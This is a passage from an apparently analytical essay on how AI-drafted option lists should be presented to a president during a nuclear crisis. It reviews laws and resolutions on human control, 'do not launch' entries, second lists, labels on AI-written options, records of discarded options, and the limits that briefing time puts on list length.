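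Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site and a weak source, also describes a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 that calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. It reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development. The objection has some basis for option lists. American doctrine, which Shanahan summarizes, counts planning and decision-making among the five functions of nuclear command and control. A rule covering all of nuclear command could therefore apply to a program that drafts options, even if the rule's supporters did not intend it to.

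The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would set design rules for systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". But it applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it probably would not cover a planning program that writes options for an officer and cannot engage a target.

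| Text | Status | Coverage of software that drafts, screens or ranks options |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and US paper, 2022 | Statement of policy | Arguable, through the word "informing" |
| Biden–Xi agreement, 2024 | Nonbinding | None |
| Section 1638 | Law, as a statement of policy | None, and Congress favored AI in planning |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Adopted without the nuclear-armed states | Possible, if "command systems" include planning |
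| Senate committee's nuclear ban, 2026 | Draft | None |
| Schiff's bill, 2026 | Draft | Explicit, but only within weapon systems |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Known from officials' accounts | None mentioned |

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) called for security agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". A president could adopt most of the available safeguards for option lists without an agreement, because presidential guidance already governs what planners write.

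### A "do not launch" entry

In Weiner's unpublished experiment, more people refused to launch when refusing was one of the listed options. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic and colleagues propose putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. They also want the page to include credible non-nuclear responses and options that signal de-escalation.

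Listing the option not to launch in the same format as a strike would take more work than adding a line. A strike's entry gives forces, timing and expected results, so a bare "do not launch" beside it would look like the absence of a plan. Planners would have to describe which forces would survive an attack if the president held fire, what the president would tell allies and the enemy, and when he or she would have to decide again. For a warning of a massive attack, they would have to acknowledge that the United States could lose its silo-based missiles but could still retaliate with submarines.

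Planners might object that every president knows he can refuse and that their job is to supply the means of attack. Weiner's result counts against the first point, at least for people who aren't presidents. The second is harder to answer, because a strike planner has no authority to draft a message to an enemy government. The State Department would have to write parts of the page before a crisis.

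If the "do not launch" option is worded so that it seems to mean doing nothing while an ally is under attack, a small nuclear strike may look like the sensible middle course. Enemies already know that a president can decline to fire, so learning that the list includes this option seems unlikely to make them doubt American resolve, though some officials may fear it would.

Slovic and colleagues believe nuclear war may be inevitable unless governments eliminate the weapons, and that belief could make military planners suspicious of their advice. But a firm believer in deterrence could adopt this entry, since it doesn't remove any strikes from the list.

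### Options written before the crisis

Keeney, Gregory and Slovic (2025), in *Proactively Planning for Possible Future Crises*, recommend that governments work through the early stages of crisis decisions in advance. The paper covers government crises of all kinds, including disasters and terrorism. They observe that leaders in a crisis often rely on brief discussions and past experience, miss important parts of the problem and choose a worse response as a result. They recommend that officials identify the main dimensions of the decision, then state the objectives, and only then generate alternatives for achieving them.

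Planners writing a nuclear list who begin with "destroy the airfield" will produce ways to destroy an airfield. If they begin with "stop the enemy from using a second weapon", they might also include a private offer or a threat to the enemy's conventional forces. The handbook that Chambers and colleagues proposed would also prepare for a crisis, but partly by recording which types of response a president would not consider. Keeney and colleagues' method would add options before anyone removed any.

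Language models are better suited to drafting options in peacetime than during a crisis. Their rarest ideas tend to appear only after hundreds of drafts, and officers have weeks to read that many in peacetime. Officers can also throw out a bad list then without consequences.

Writing options in advance, as the proposal recommends, does not ensure variety. Planners also wrote SIOP-62 in advance, and it offered little. Prepared options also go out of date and may not fit the actual crisis. Writing new ones can be slow even in peacetime, as Nixon's White House found. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are not new and that officials have given this kind of preparation little attention. Their case studies illustrate the methods but cannot show that leaders who used them chose better.

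### A second list from other authors

Slovic and colleagues also call for "independent challenges" to a leader's thinking, along with checklists and deliberate delays. They do not specify a second option list, but a natural form of challenge would be to give the same intelligence to a group that had not seen the first list and have it write its own. Kennedy did something similar in October 1962 when he asked one group to develop a plan for a blockade and another to develop one for an air strike, although he had already chosen those two options.

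The European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European leaders, ran a workshop in which groups of younger specialists, including military advisers and technology developers, played through one simulated nuclear crisis three times. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports that decisions often depended more on who spoke with confidence than on the data. Participants also noted that hierarchies can silence dissent. With a written second list, someone who would not interrupt a general might still propose an option that the general had left out.

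In the first round the groups had only ordinary diplomatic options, intelligence updates and discussion. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. In the third, before the group discussed the choice, software also flagged points where bias might enter, but it did not recommend anything. A similar program could check an option list and warn, for example, that all five entries are strikes. Pogrebna and Paul found that AI sometimes broadened the alternatives people considered and sometimes made them certain too early. The evidence is limited, and every group played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement in the last one.

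Participants also trusted the AI when it agreed with them and dismissed it when it did not. A president could treat a second list the same way, reading whichever one supported the choice they already preferred. The two lists may also leave out the same things if both groups work from the same guidance. Asking a second language model to write the other list would save time but add little, because different models tend to produce similar ideas. A second group needs clearances, intelligence and hours to work. It would be practical in cases that are not time-critical, which is where Post, in his interview with NTI, wants procedures to require wide consultation.

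### Labels on the machine's entries

Shanahan wants the use of generative AI in nuclear planning assessments to be disclosed, and he argues that national leaders must understand what role AI played in the recommendations they receive. A stricter rule, which he does not propose, would mark each machine-written option on the list.

A "Written by AI" label would be hard to apply accurately. An officer may write an option, a model may shorten it, and a second program may rank it third. The label would be wrong for that option, but leaving it off would be misleading. Separate labels for drafting, screening, ranking and summarizing would be more accurate, but they would clutter a page that a president may have to read in minutes.

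It is also unclear how a president would use the information. The West Point cadets followed an algorithm more often when they believed it had been extensively tested, so a label could increase trust in a bad entry. A label could also give a president an excuse to ignore a good entry. One participant in the European workshop complained, "we didn't know what it was optimising for". A label stating the tool's aim, such as "ranked by speed and military damage", might therefore be more useful than one naming the author.

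Testing would help decide which label to use. The FAS memo recommends that Strategic Command and other agencies develop a common method for assessing AI risks and test the tools with human operators in realistic conditions, including when the operators are "tired, distracted, or under pressure". Testers could remove an important option from a list and count how many officers notice with each kind of label and with no label.

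### A record of what the software threw out

Labels cannot show which options were left off a list. To show that, a staff would need to record each discarded option and the reason for cutting it. Both 2026 Senate texts contain similar requirements for autonomous weapons. The committee's draft would require these weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, and Schiff's would add "human operator actions", in enough detail for reviewers to check compliance after an engagement. Neither would require a record of options cut from a leader's list, so such a record is a possible measure with no known sponsor.

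A review after a nuclear exchange would come too late, so part of the record would have to appear on the page the president reads during the crisis. In the earlier invented example, software reduced nine kinds of action to three. A footnote could list the other six: "Not shown: higher alert (ranked fourth), cyberattack (no approved plan), blockade (ships too far away), sanctions, private offer, 72-hour pause (no forces to check)". It would take about ten seconds to read and would let a president ask why a pause needs forces.

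Such a record has several weaknesses. A tool that generates thousands of drafts would produce a log too long to read, so someone would have to group the discards by kind, which could hide a distinctive option. A rule leaves a clear reason for each cut, but a language model's explanation for ranking an offer last may be plausible and have little to do with the actual ranking. Officers may also avoid requesting politically awkward options if they expect Congress or a successor to read the log. Someone also has to review the records, and Liang reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds in the same year that the Senate committee wanted to give the office more AI systems to test.

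### How long a list can be

Nearly all of these measures would make the page longer, which matters most when a president has only minutes. If the president has eight minutes and a briefer needs 30 seconds for each option, briefing *n* options leaves 8 − *n*/2 minutes to compare *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs.

| Options | Time to hear them | Time left to decide | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
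| 3 | 1.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10 |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 45 |
| 16 | 8 minutes | None | 120 |

These figures are invented, and nobody weighs all 45 pairs, because people reject some options at once. But the figures show that even a modest list can use up most of the time for thinking and questions. If a briefer groups the options, presenting three kinds of action and then three versions of the one the president picks, the president hears six descriptions instead of nine, which saves a minute and a half. Grouping also keeps restraint from being a single option in a list of strikes. However, a president who picks "nuclear strike" first may never hear the versions of the other kinds of action.

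Deadlines of a few minutes are the exception, so a sensible rule could set a short, fixed page of options for missile warning and require a longer list, with a second set of authors, whenever there is time. Officials would need to agree beforehand on who decides that there is time, since a staff used to the short page may use it in a slow crisis out of habit.

A longer list of strikes carries a different danger, because a small strike may make nuclear use more acceptable. The Pentagon's 2026 review is considering adding limited nuclear options, while Slovic and colleagues want more non-nuclear ones. Both could lengthen the list but push a president in opposite directions. A rule could require at least one non-nuclear alternative, developed to the same standard, for every nuclear option added. Supporters of limited options could reasonably object if this delayed a strike needed to answer an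 enemy's nuclear attack, although planners could do the extra work in peacetime.

Planners also cannot offer options that forces are unable to carry out, because these waste time and may lead a president to give an order that fails. But if the only obstacle to a blockade is that the ships are four days away, planners can list it as "available in four days", since the president may be able to wait. If an option is unavailable because nobody has written a plan for it, that gap should be found before a crisis, while the president can still order a plan.
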